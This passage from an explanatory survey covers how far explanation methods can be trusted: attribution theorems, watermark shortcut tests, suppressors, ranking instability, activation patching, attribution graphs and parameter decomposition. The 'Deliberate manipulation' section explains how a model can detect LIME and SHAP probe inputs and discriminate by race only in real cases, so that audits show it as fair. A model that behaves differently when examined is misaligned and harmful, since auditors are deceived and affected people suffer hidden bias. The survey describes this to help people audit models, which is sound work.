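| the smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the smaller of 3x and 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A complete attribution method must give x a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 in all three models, even though a small increase in x raises the first model's output, doesn't change the second's and lowers the third's.

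Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. Their form of linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Completeness then fixes the score as that function's value minus its average over the baseline. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients therefore agree on such models and have the same weakness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the explained case and any score for the input, some model has both.

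The proof requires that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. It also requires a family of possible models flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a few straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of modest size are usually flexible enough.

Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether a model is sensitive to small changes in an input. The rule has some probability of correctly identifying a sensitive model and some probability of correctly identifying an insensitive one. By the theorem, these probabilities add up to at most 1 when each is taken for the model on which the rule does worst, and a coin toss already achieves that total. The same limit applies to deciding whether to raise or lower an input to get a higher output, as a rejected loan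 applicant needs to do. A user can answer both questions correctly from the gradient, which is not complete, if the change is small enough.

### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem allows any model in the family, including awkward ones that training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a result about averages. One example is the set of models ax² − x, where a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. If the baseline is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 half the time, the score is 0.36a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.78. The score therefore has the wrong sign for about 31 per cent of these models.

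They put the error rate at a quarter or more for a wider family of models of this kind. This bound holds for a baseline with mean 0, a condition their proposition does not state. With a baseline that is always 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 0.2 and has the wrong sign for only 2 per cent of the models. A baseline close to the explained case makes the score behave more like a slope.

They also tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores predicted which direction was better and which inputs the output was most sensitive to. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient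 over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to chance. The tabular results are more relevant to practice, because the image tests covered single pixels and people usually read a heatmap for regions.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out what a user must know about a model before an explanation helps. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. Both become informative when the model is known to be simple enough. For example, if a tree can make only one split, a non-zero marginal Shapley value identifies the feature it splits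 on, and no other feature can affect any prediction. If the gradient of a one-variable function is 5 and can change by at most 1 per unit of input, the output must keep rising for the next five units.

This makes the worst-case objection more precise but does not remove it. The user needs a limit on the model's complexity, and a limit on its slope alone does not make complete and linear methods reliable. Using a model made of shallow trees is not enough either, because hundreds of them added together can behave like one very deep tree.

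Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1, and an auditor wants to know whether the output changes by 0.01 or more when an input rises by up to 0.05. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. Testing eleven random points in the range will therefore find a difference with at least 91 per cent probability. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several inputs can change together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten inputs. The method may still be practical for one important question, but it does not produce a general-purpose score for every input.

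Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no single attribution method can always provide recourse, by pointing to a useful change, and also avoid sudden jumps when the input changes slightly. For example, a grant might be open to people who work at most 10 or at least 30 hours a week, and applicants might be able to change their hours by up to 10.5. Someone working 19 hours could then qualify only by working less, and someone working 21 hours only by working more. A score that points the right way must be negative at 19 hours and positive at 21. If it doesn't jump, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no change even though applicants could qualify by changing their hours. Fokkema and colleagues discuss ways round this, including returning several attributions, so that an applicant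 working 20 hours sees both options.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Developers often use attribution to look for shortcuts. In a well-known 2019 case, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a photographer's watermark highlighted in pictures of horses and traced it to a shortcut in the data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such highlighting depends on what the model has learned.

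They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was informative. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it did not appear at all. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture:

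| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row relied on the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. A useful attribution method should distinguish them from the networks in the second row.

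The team applied Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), Deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The last three methods pass the output score back through the layers. In all three groups of networks, the watermark area received about twice the average importance per pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was removed from the same pictures.

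| Factor | Share of the variation in importance it explains |
|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent in the test picture | 45–67% |
| Training with an informative or an uninformative watermark | 2–3% |
| All three kinds of training | 8–31% |

The last row is higher mainly because the watermark received the *most* importance in the networks trained without one. Training did affect the scores, then, but in a way that would mislead someone looking for a shortcut. For the networks trained with an informative watermark, its absence was as informative as its presence, because it made a cat more likely. The scores for pictures without a watermark showed no sign of this.

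Clark and colleagues attribute the result to salience, meaning visual properties such as brightness and sharp edges. To test this, they reversed the colour coding so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same, and the networks classified them about equally well. But Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now assigned the area less importance with the watermark than without it, as did Integrated Gradients for networks trained on watermarked pictures. The baseline is a likely reason, because a bright pixel's value is far from zero in one coding and close to zero in the other.

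These scores may still have described the networks correctly. The networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dogs carried one, so the watermark did affect their outputs. The team used absolute values, so the scores don't show whether the watermark pushed a prediction towards "dog" or "cat". They tested one type of network and kept the methods' default settings, so other combinations may do better. But someone looking for a shortcut has only the heatmap, which looked much the same whether or not the network had learned one.

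Adebayo and colleagues had introduced a simpler test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, or trained it on randomly assigned labels, and compared its heatmaps with those from the normally trained network. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot reveal much about what the network has learned. The watermark test is harder to pass, because all its networks classify well and differ only in what they learned about the watermark.

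### Shortcuts that attribution does find

Attribution methods have also had successes. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that grouping similar heatmaps has exposed several real shortcuts, including photographers' watermarks in horse pictures, but that it works best when the shortcut always appears in roughly the same place. *H-Sets* (2026) describes a method that highlighted a planted patch instead of the handwritten digit beside it. Neither result shows whether the method would have ignored the feature in a model that had not learned to use it.

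Comparing models is a better test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of a shortcut in 11 steps, so that classifiers rely less and less on the real content of the images. A good method should give that content less importance as this happens. TCAV, which scores human-chosen concepts rather than pixels, showed no significant relationship on either of two datasets (correlations of 0.27 and −0.42).

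A heatmap of a test image cannot highlight something missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training pictures. It often classified sheep without the patch as cows. In one of these pictures, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep, although the error occurred because the patch was missing. Tracing the prediction back to the training examples revealed the problem.

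### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues propose that an input should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They show that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual Shapley values fail this test because they give non-zero scores to suppressors, such as breakfast in the diabetes clinic.

Researchers can measure the problem by building data with a known correct answer. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, used small images containing T-shaped and L-shaped figures. The background noise was independent from pixel to pixel in one version and correlated between neighbouring pixels in the other. Correlation turns the pixels around a figure into suppressors, because a model can use them to estimate and subtract the noise inside the figure. The researchers counted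 only attributions to the figures as correct. Averaged over 16 attribution methods, precision was lower with the correlated background. The best forms of whitening, which transforms the inputs to remove their correlations, nearly restored precision, though the benefit varied between methods. But the researchers had to train new models on the transformed images, so whitening does not correct the explanation of an existing model.

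Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, correct the scores afterwards. They start with a local linear summary such as LIME's and convert its weights into estimates of how each input varies with the output. In a linear model, this amounts to replacing a weight with a covariance. For the clinic's predictor, the covariance of breakfast with the output is

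0.0168 × 250 − 0.0067 × 625 ≈ 0

where 0.0168 and −0.0067 are the weights on glucose and breakfast, 250 is the covariance of the two inputs and 625 is the variance of breakfast. The corresponding figure for glucose is 5.1, so only glucose gets credit. In their tests, this approach reduced false credit more than the other methods did. However, a covariance also gives credit to an input that the program never reads, if that input correlates with one it does read.

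Attribution can also credit inputs that are pure noise. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated data with 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the outcome. The table shows the percentage of the total attribution that went to the others:

| Rule that generates the outcome | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | LIME | AGOP-IxG | Equal credit for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 75 |
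| Nonlinear | 40.9 | 45.3 | 61.9 | 24.4 | 75 |
| Interactions | 49.6 | 52.6 | 62.9 | 40.2 | 70 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, which filters out directions in which the model's output rarely varies. The reference answer comes from the rule that generated the data, but the trained networks may not have followed that rule. On the two harder tasks, they fitted every training label, including labels that random noise had changed. They may well have used irrelevant inputs to do so, in which case those inputs deserved some of the credit they received.

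The dispute over suppressors is similar. Someone explaining the program can defend a non-zero score for breakfast, because typing in a different amount changes the estimate. Haufe and colleagues reply that people use scores to judge whether a model is sound, to discover relationships or to choose interventions, and that a suppressor's score is misleading for these purposes. In their example, X₁ = Y − X₂, and the best model's output is independent of X₂ even though the model puts weight on it. Suppose X₂ is a person's sex, coded as a number. If an auditor sees the weight on sex and removes that input, the model has to predict from X₁ alone, and its predictions will then depend on sex.

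But the proposed test is too strict for some models. Martin and Haufe point out that two inputs can each be independent of the outcome and still determine it together. For example, this happens when two independent binary inputs are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 only when they differ. An attribution method that gave credit to either input would fail the test, even though both are needed to determine the outcome. One of the tasks with T- and L-shaped figures has this structure, and its answer key marks both figures as important.

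An attribution score that credits a suppressor correctly reflects what the model responds to, but it is wrong to treat the score as evidence about the outcome. A developer can check for this by also testing whether each input is associated with the outcome on its own. If the model uses an input that has no such association, the input may be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and neither is a reason to remove it.

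### Retraining changes the ranking

The evidence so far concerns explanations of a fixed model. Developers also retrain models, and the most important input may change even if accuracy does not. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable for some collinear inputs, meaning inputs that correlate strongly with one another. They consider three properties of a ranking:

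- It is *faithful* if it puts one input above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is *stable* if it stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It is *complete* if it has no ties. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.)

Suppose retraining can produce one model that gives input A a higher score than B, and another that does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one input first, say A. If the ranking is stable, it also puts A first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model's scores. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

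The argument requires that both models can arise, and they can if A and B are interchangeable in the data and training involves some randomness. For example, one run may use a patient's weight in kilograms early on and leave little for weight in pounds to add, while the next run does the reverse. In a dataset on breast cancer, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 retrained tree ensembles, the order of their attribution scores had a flip rate of 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the order were random.

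To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree ensembles on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated inputs had a flip rate above 10 per cent. Datasets with many inputs are more likely to count, because a single unstable pair is enough. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 per cent for the rest.

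Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a loan dataset, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much. Some of the measured instability came from changes in the test set. Keeping the test set fixed for the breast cancer data reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37 to 23 per cent.

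They propose training many models and averaging the scores, and reporting a tie if the difference between two inputs is too small to trust. With 25 models, the flip rate for correlated inputs fell below 1 per cent in a main test on synthetic data. This takes 25 times as much training, although they estimate that starting with five models and adding more only where needed would reduce the average to about 12 models.

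Some pairs need far more. The number of models required for a flip rate of 5 per cent is about

2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference between the two average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which means about 120 models. With 25, the flip rate was still 29.8 per cent. Caraker and colleagues report zero flips with 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from. If they drew each model at most once, every average of 50 would be the same average.

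Averaging also changes what the scores explain. In a simulation of loan applications, the main reason given to 43 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants would have depended on which of 25 models assessed them. The average gives each applicant a stable reason, but the one model that rejected the applicant may have relied on something else. The average is better for describing what models trained on these data tend to use, but explaining a particular decision requires the scores of the model that made it.

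### Deliberate manipulation

A developer can also make the scores misleading on purpose. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a program can detect the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create and treat them differently. For example, it can discriminate by race in real cases and rely on a harmless input in artificial ones. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues reproduced the attack on a dataset about criminal defendants and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the bias much better than either method alone. In one test in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), SHAP ranked a decoy input first in 87 per cent of explanations and race first in 4 per cent, while the paper's own method ranked race first in 90.5 per cent. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), even a company that publishes all of a model's predictions can make a biased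 model look fair if the auditor relies on such explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

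## Which internal components of a model determined a prediction?

Inspecting a model directly means studying the values it computes between input and output, and the weights that compute them. Anyone who has the weights can also experiment. They can stop a run at any point, replace an internal value and let the rest of the calculation continue. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model:

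H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Overwriting H₂ is an intervention in the strict sense, because H₂ no longer depends on H₁. The equations contain no noise, so the same input and the same change always give the same output, and we can determine the effect of a particular change with certainty. It is much harder to determine what the change reveals about how the network normally works.

### Activation patching

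Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the target prompt and record the output.
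3. Run it on the target prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one.

To measure the effect, let g be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The share of the source behaviour that the patch recovers is

recovery = (g patched − g target) / (g source − g target)

Suppose g is 4 for the source, −3 for the target and 2.6 for the patched run. The recovery is then 5.6/7 = 0.8. Recovery is negative if the patch moves the output the wrong way, and exceeds 1 if it moves the output too far. Asiaee replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which can overstate a component's effect. If a patch recovers 1 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, the true average is 0.25, but the average after this replacement is 0.5.

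Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and words. Before the first layer, the activation at the word "in" contains nothing about either building, so patching it has almost no effect. After the last layer, the model computes the next word from this activation alone, so patching it gives full recovery. Recovery rises at the layers where information about the building reaches "in".

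If the output doesn't change, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere, but the network may hold two copies of it and answer "Paris" only if both change. Patching also reveals only what differs between the prompts. The answer to both prompts is a city, so patching would miss the components that make the model name a city.

### Circuits

Most behaviours involve several components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a *circuit* as a graph of components that shows how they causally interact to produce a behaviour. One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Shapley Flow) traced this behaviour to certain *attention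 heads*, the parts of a network that move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. "S-Inhibition" heads then reduce the attention to "John", and "Name Mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Asiaee measured how much of this behaviour patching could restore. Patching 13 of the model's 144 heads gave an average recovery of 0.972, but patching three Name Movers alone gave 0.964. Patching the Name Movers supplies the answer directly, so recovery doesn't depend on the heads that compute it. High recovery therefore shows that a set of heads can restore the answer, but the set may leave out most of the calculation.

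### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons often have several unrelated roles, which makes graphs of them hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a method developed at Anthropic, use smaller units called *features*. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks, the parts that process each word position separately. The training minimises

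Σ (true MLP output − reproduced output)² + a penalty on active features

The penalty keeps most features inactive on any one input, and many of the active ones correspond to concepts people can recognise. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. Its most likely next token matched that of the original 18-layer model on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the two models might agree more often on easier text.

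To explain a single prompt, researchers adjust the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as "error nodes", and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The *attribution graph* then shows how the tokens, active features and error nodes contribute to the output. The strength of an arrow is the source's activation times a weight, so a feature with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG".

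The exact match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. A better measure is how much of the graph's influence comes from the unexplained error nodes. In one example graph, tokens and features accounted for 80 per cent of the inputs to the nodes, weighted by importance, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. Researchers then prune the graph to make it readable, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a further 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

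A model that imitates another perfectly could still work differently inside, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and the imitation, the results were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable as hypotheses about short steps than as accounts of a long calculation.

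Ameisen and colleagues also give examples where the method fails:

- After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out how the model found the word, because the attention patterns are fixed.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a garbled request to write malware. Almost all nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source.
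- A model may answer a question because something switched off its "can't answer" features. The graph normally shows only active features, so it misses this.

### Does the network implement a stated algorithm?

Researchers can also start from a stated algorithm and test whether it is a *causal abstraction* of the network. They use the same swaps as interchange intervention training, but without changing the network's weights.

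Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Running the algorithm on the base input, but with the value of S from the source, gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activations thought to hold S from the network's source run into its base run. The network should also return 12 if those activations hold S, but it would return 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if they held only a. Its ordinary answers would be correct in either case, so they wouldn't reveal the mistake.

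The share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree depends heavily on which swaps the researcher tries. Asiaee tested reduced versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every retained unit had some probability of receiving its value from another image:

| How the units were reduced | Agreement, 10% swapped | Agreement, 50% swapped |
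|---|---|---|
| Keep those that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep a random half | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With few swaps, even a random half of the units agrees with the full network 95 per cent of the time. A high score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a deliberately poor explanation.

### Splitting up the weights

The methods described so far analyze activations. *Parameter decomposition* is instead an attempt to split the weights into parts with separate functions, so that a given prediction depends on only a few of them.

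A network that computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ has weights (2, 3), which can be split into (2, 0) and (0, 3) or into (1, 1) and (1, 2). When only x₁ is active, the first split needs one part to give the right answer, while the second needs both. The first split is therefore the simpler description if the inputs usually occur separately. If they always occur together, leaving the weights unsplit is simpler. The "right" parts therefore depend on the data as well as the network.

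Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, turned this idea into a training objective with three terms:

- Faithfulness: the parts must add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: for each input, the few parts with the highest attribution must reproduce the network's output on their own.
- Simplicity: each part should use as few independent directions in as few layers as possible.

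Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks in which they could work out what the parts should be. One network compressed five inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructed them. The method found a part for each input, whereas a standard matrix decomposition could have found at most two parts. The directions of the parts were almost exactly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but their magnitudes were about 11 per cent too small. Braun and colleagues describe training on this network as very brittle. The method also separated 100 functions that another network computed with only 50 neurons, though less cleanly when the neurons were spread over two layers.

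*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor called VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD makes each part as simple as a matrix can be and learns which parts matter at each token. It also uses a harder test, which requires that the supposedly unimportant parts can be weakened in *any* combination, and it searches for the combinations that do the most damage. The test covers combinations because two parts can cancel each other out, in which case removing both has no effect, although removing either one does.

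About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. The table shows how well the split-up model predicted text. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Weights used | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
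| Unimportant parts randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The small rise in error from 2.71 to 2.94 is a considerable loss, because most of training goes into the last small improvements. The harder test also exposed a weakness. The predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and by 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but unused parts should not matter this much.

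Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the method easier to scale. Their version, ASPD, links each part of the weights to a feature in the activations, and trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the whole model's output. They tested one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

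| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

On Qwen-3-8B, a simpler method based on transcoders did about as well as ASPD, at 60 per cent. Cao and colleagues split up all 72 weight matrices only for GPT-2 small, where they found parts that match known steps of the Mary-and-John circuit. Removing one pair of these parts largely suppressed the S-Inhibition attention pattern. This is direct evidence about a step in a small model, but splitting up a single matrix from an 8-billion-parameter model is still far from explaining how such a model reaches an answer.

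### What the evidence supports

In the refusal example that Joshi and colleagues use, evidence at each of Pearl's three levels supports some claims but not others.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of jailbreak |
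| A particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt | The change would have worked in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first row can mislead because an earlier layer may influence both the activations and the refusal. Suppose the earlier layer detects violent words, changes the later activations and triggers refusal by another route. A decoder could then predict refusal from those later activations, although changing them would not affect whether the model refuses.

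Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. The difficulty is with claims about concepts, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with any activation changed. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else.

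In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu argue that papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the chosen components include all the relevant causal paths, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant path, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest. Of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited, none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a successful test score as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so to some extent.

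In a second audit, two people independently checked 30 papers and also found no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text. The ten papers are better evidence, though Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and one person coded them. Neither audit shows how common the omission is in the field, or that the papers' conclusions are wrong.

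### Several explanations for one behaviour

The missing assumptions matter because different explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough that the team could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal abstraction test for one network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations.

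The example with three numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that three hidden units hold a, b and c, and the output adds them. The algorithm that first computes a + b passes every swap if we assign the first two units to that sum. So does the algorithm that first computes b + c, if we assign the last two units to that sum. The network adds all three numbers in one step, so it does neither addition first.

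A model may also use different mechanisms for different examples of what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found from variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on one another's examples. A search for a single circuit then mixes several real ones. The paper proposes first grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses to test.

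### States the model does not normally reach

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can create combinations of internal values unlike those in ordinary runs. Suppose component B always takes the same value as an earlier component A. If both are 0 and a researcher sets B to 2, the network is in a state that no input could produce. Its response may come from a path it never normally uses. The book recommends controls, such as patching unrelated states and testing on new families of prompts.

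Patching one component at a time also leaves out states that would distinguish between explanations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse this problem. In the example, compare two possible formulas for the output:

| Experiment | A | B | Output if a + b | Output if a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
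| Patch A, let B follow | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The formulas give the same results in the first three experiments. In the last two, changing B from 0 to 2 while A is 1 adds 2 under the first formula and 4 under the second. A researcher who measured B's effect only with A at 0 would not know whether B had the same effect at other values of A.

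Kadu and colleagues ran the missing experiments on the Mary-and-John circuit, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. Changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median case, though the largest deviation within a case was typically 17.4 per cent. The simple measurement therefore held up well on average for these heads. The experiments fixed the Name Mover's output by hand, so they did not test how the S-Inhibition head normally influences that output. A repetition on 24 new prompts again found small deviations. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their deviations were too close to numerical noise.

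### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by changing the weights there and checking that the model's answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best one to edit, or that edits work better where the localization evidence is stronger. The paper compares edit success with the strength of this evidence and finds that the two do not always match, and that edits elsewhere in the network can work better.

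An edit can change a model's answer even when it is made in a different layer from the one that retrieves the fact. Suppose an early layer retrieves "Paris" and a later one passes it on to the output. Editing the later layer can replace "Paris" with "Rome", although the fact came from the earlier one. Patching measures the effect of changing one activation during one run, whereas an edit changes the weights for every later prompt. Anyone editing a fact should therefore compare edits in several places, and check the model's answers to related questions as well as the edited one.

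### How much certainty is enough?

One response to these problems is to make the tests more rigorous. Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they look good, which makes ordinary error margins too narrow. Asiaee's method requires researchers to state in advance which inputs and interventions a claim covers, then computes a margin that remains valid however often they check. For the circuit with 13 heads, 102 tests were enough to establish with 95 per cent confidence that average recovery was at least 0.90, and 357 were enough for 0.95. A simpler method with the same guarantee needed 1,875 tests to establish 0.90.

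Such a certificate rules out a lucky sample, but as Asiaee says, it does not show that the circuit is the only one or that recovery is the right measure. The three Name Movers also pass the test for 0.95, after 840 tests, even though they leave out most of the known circuit.

Another response is to stop looking for a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe a movement towards "pragmatic interpretability", whose supporters judge methods by measurable results instead of by whether they explain the model. On this view, a developer who can make a model refuse harmful requests by changing certain activations doesn't need to know whether those activations are the true refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that interventions that work on a benchmark often fail under distribution shift, and that causal assumptions help predict when they will fail.

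The pragmatic view is reasonable when the developer can test the intended use. If changing some activations reliably produces refusals on new prompts of the kind users send, it does not matter whether a second mechanism exists elsewhere. But disabling a circuit removes a dangerous ability only if no other circuit can produce it, and no number of successful patches can establish that.

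## When can an explanation guide an intervention in the world?

Many people who use explanation tools want to know what to change, not only how a model reached its output. The SHAP software's documentation includes a warning about using them this way, which Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's creators, helped write.

### Bugs and renewals

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business and train a tree ensemble to predict who will renew. SHAP ranks the discount, advertising spending and bugs reported as the most important of the eight inputs. Customers who report more bugs appear more likely to renew, and those with larger discounts appear less likely to.

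The simulation has the following causal graph. The model does not see product need or bugs encountered.

| Cause | What it directly affects |
|---|---|
| Product need (hidden) | Renewal, discount, usage, bugs reported |
| Bugs encountered (hidden) | Renewal, bugs reported |
| Usage | Renewal, bugs encountered, ad spending |
| Time since last upgrade | Renewal, ad spending |
| Sales calls | Renewal, product need, interactions |
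| Interactions, discount, economy | Renewal |

Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more willing to report them. They also tend to renew. The sales staff save their largest discounts for customers who seem uninterested, and many of those leave anyway.

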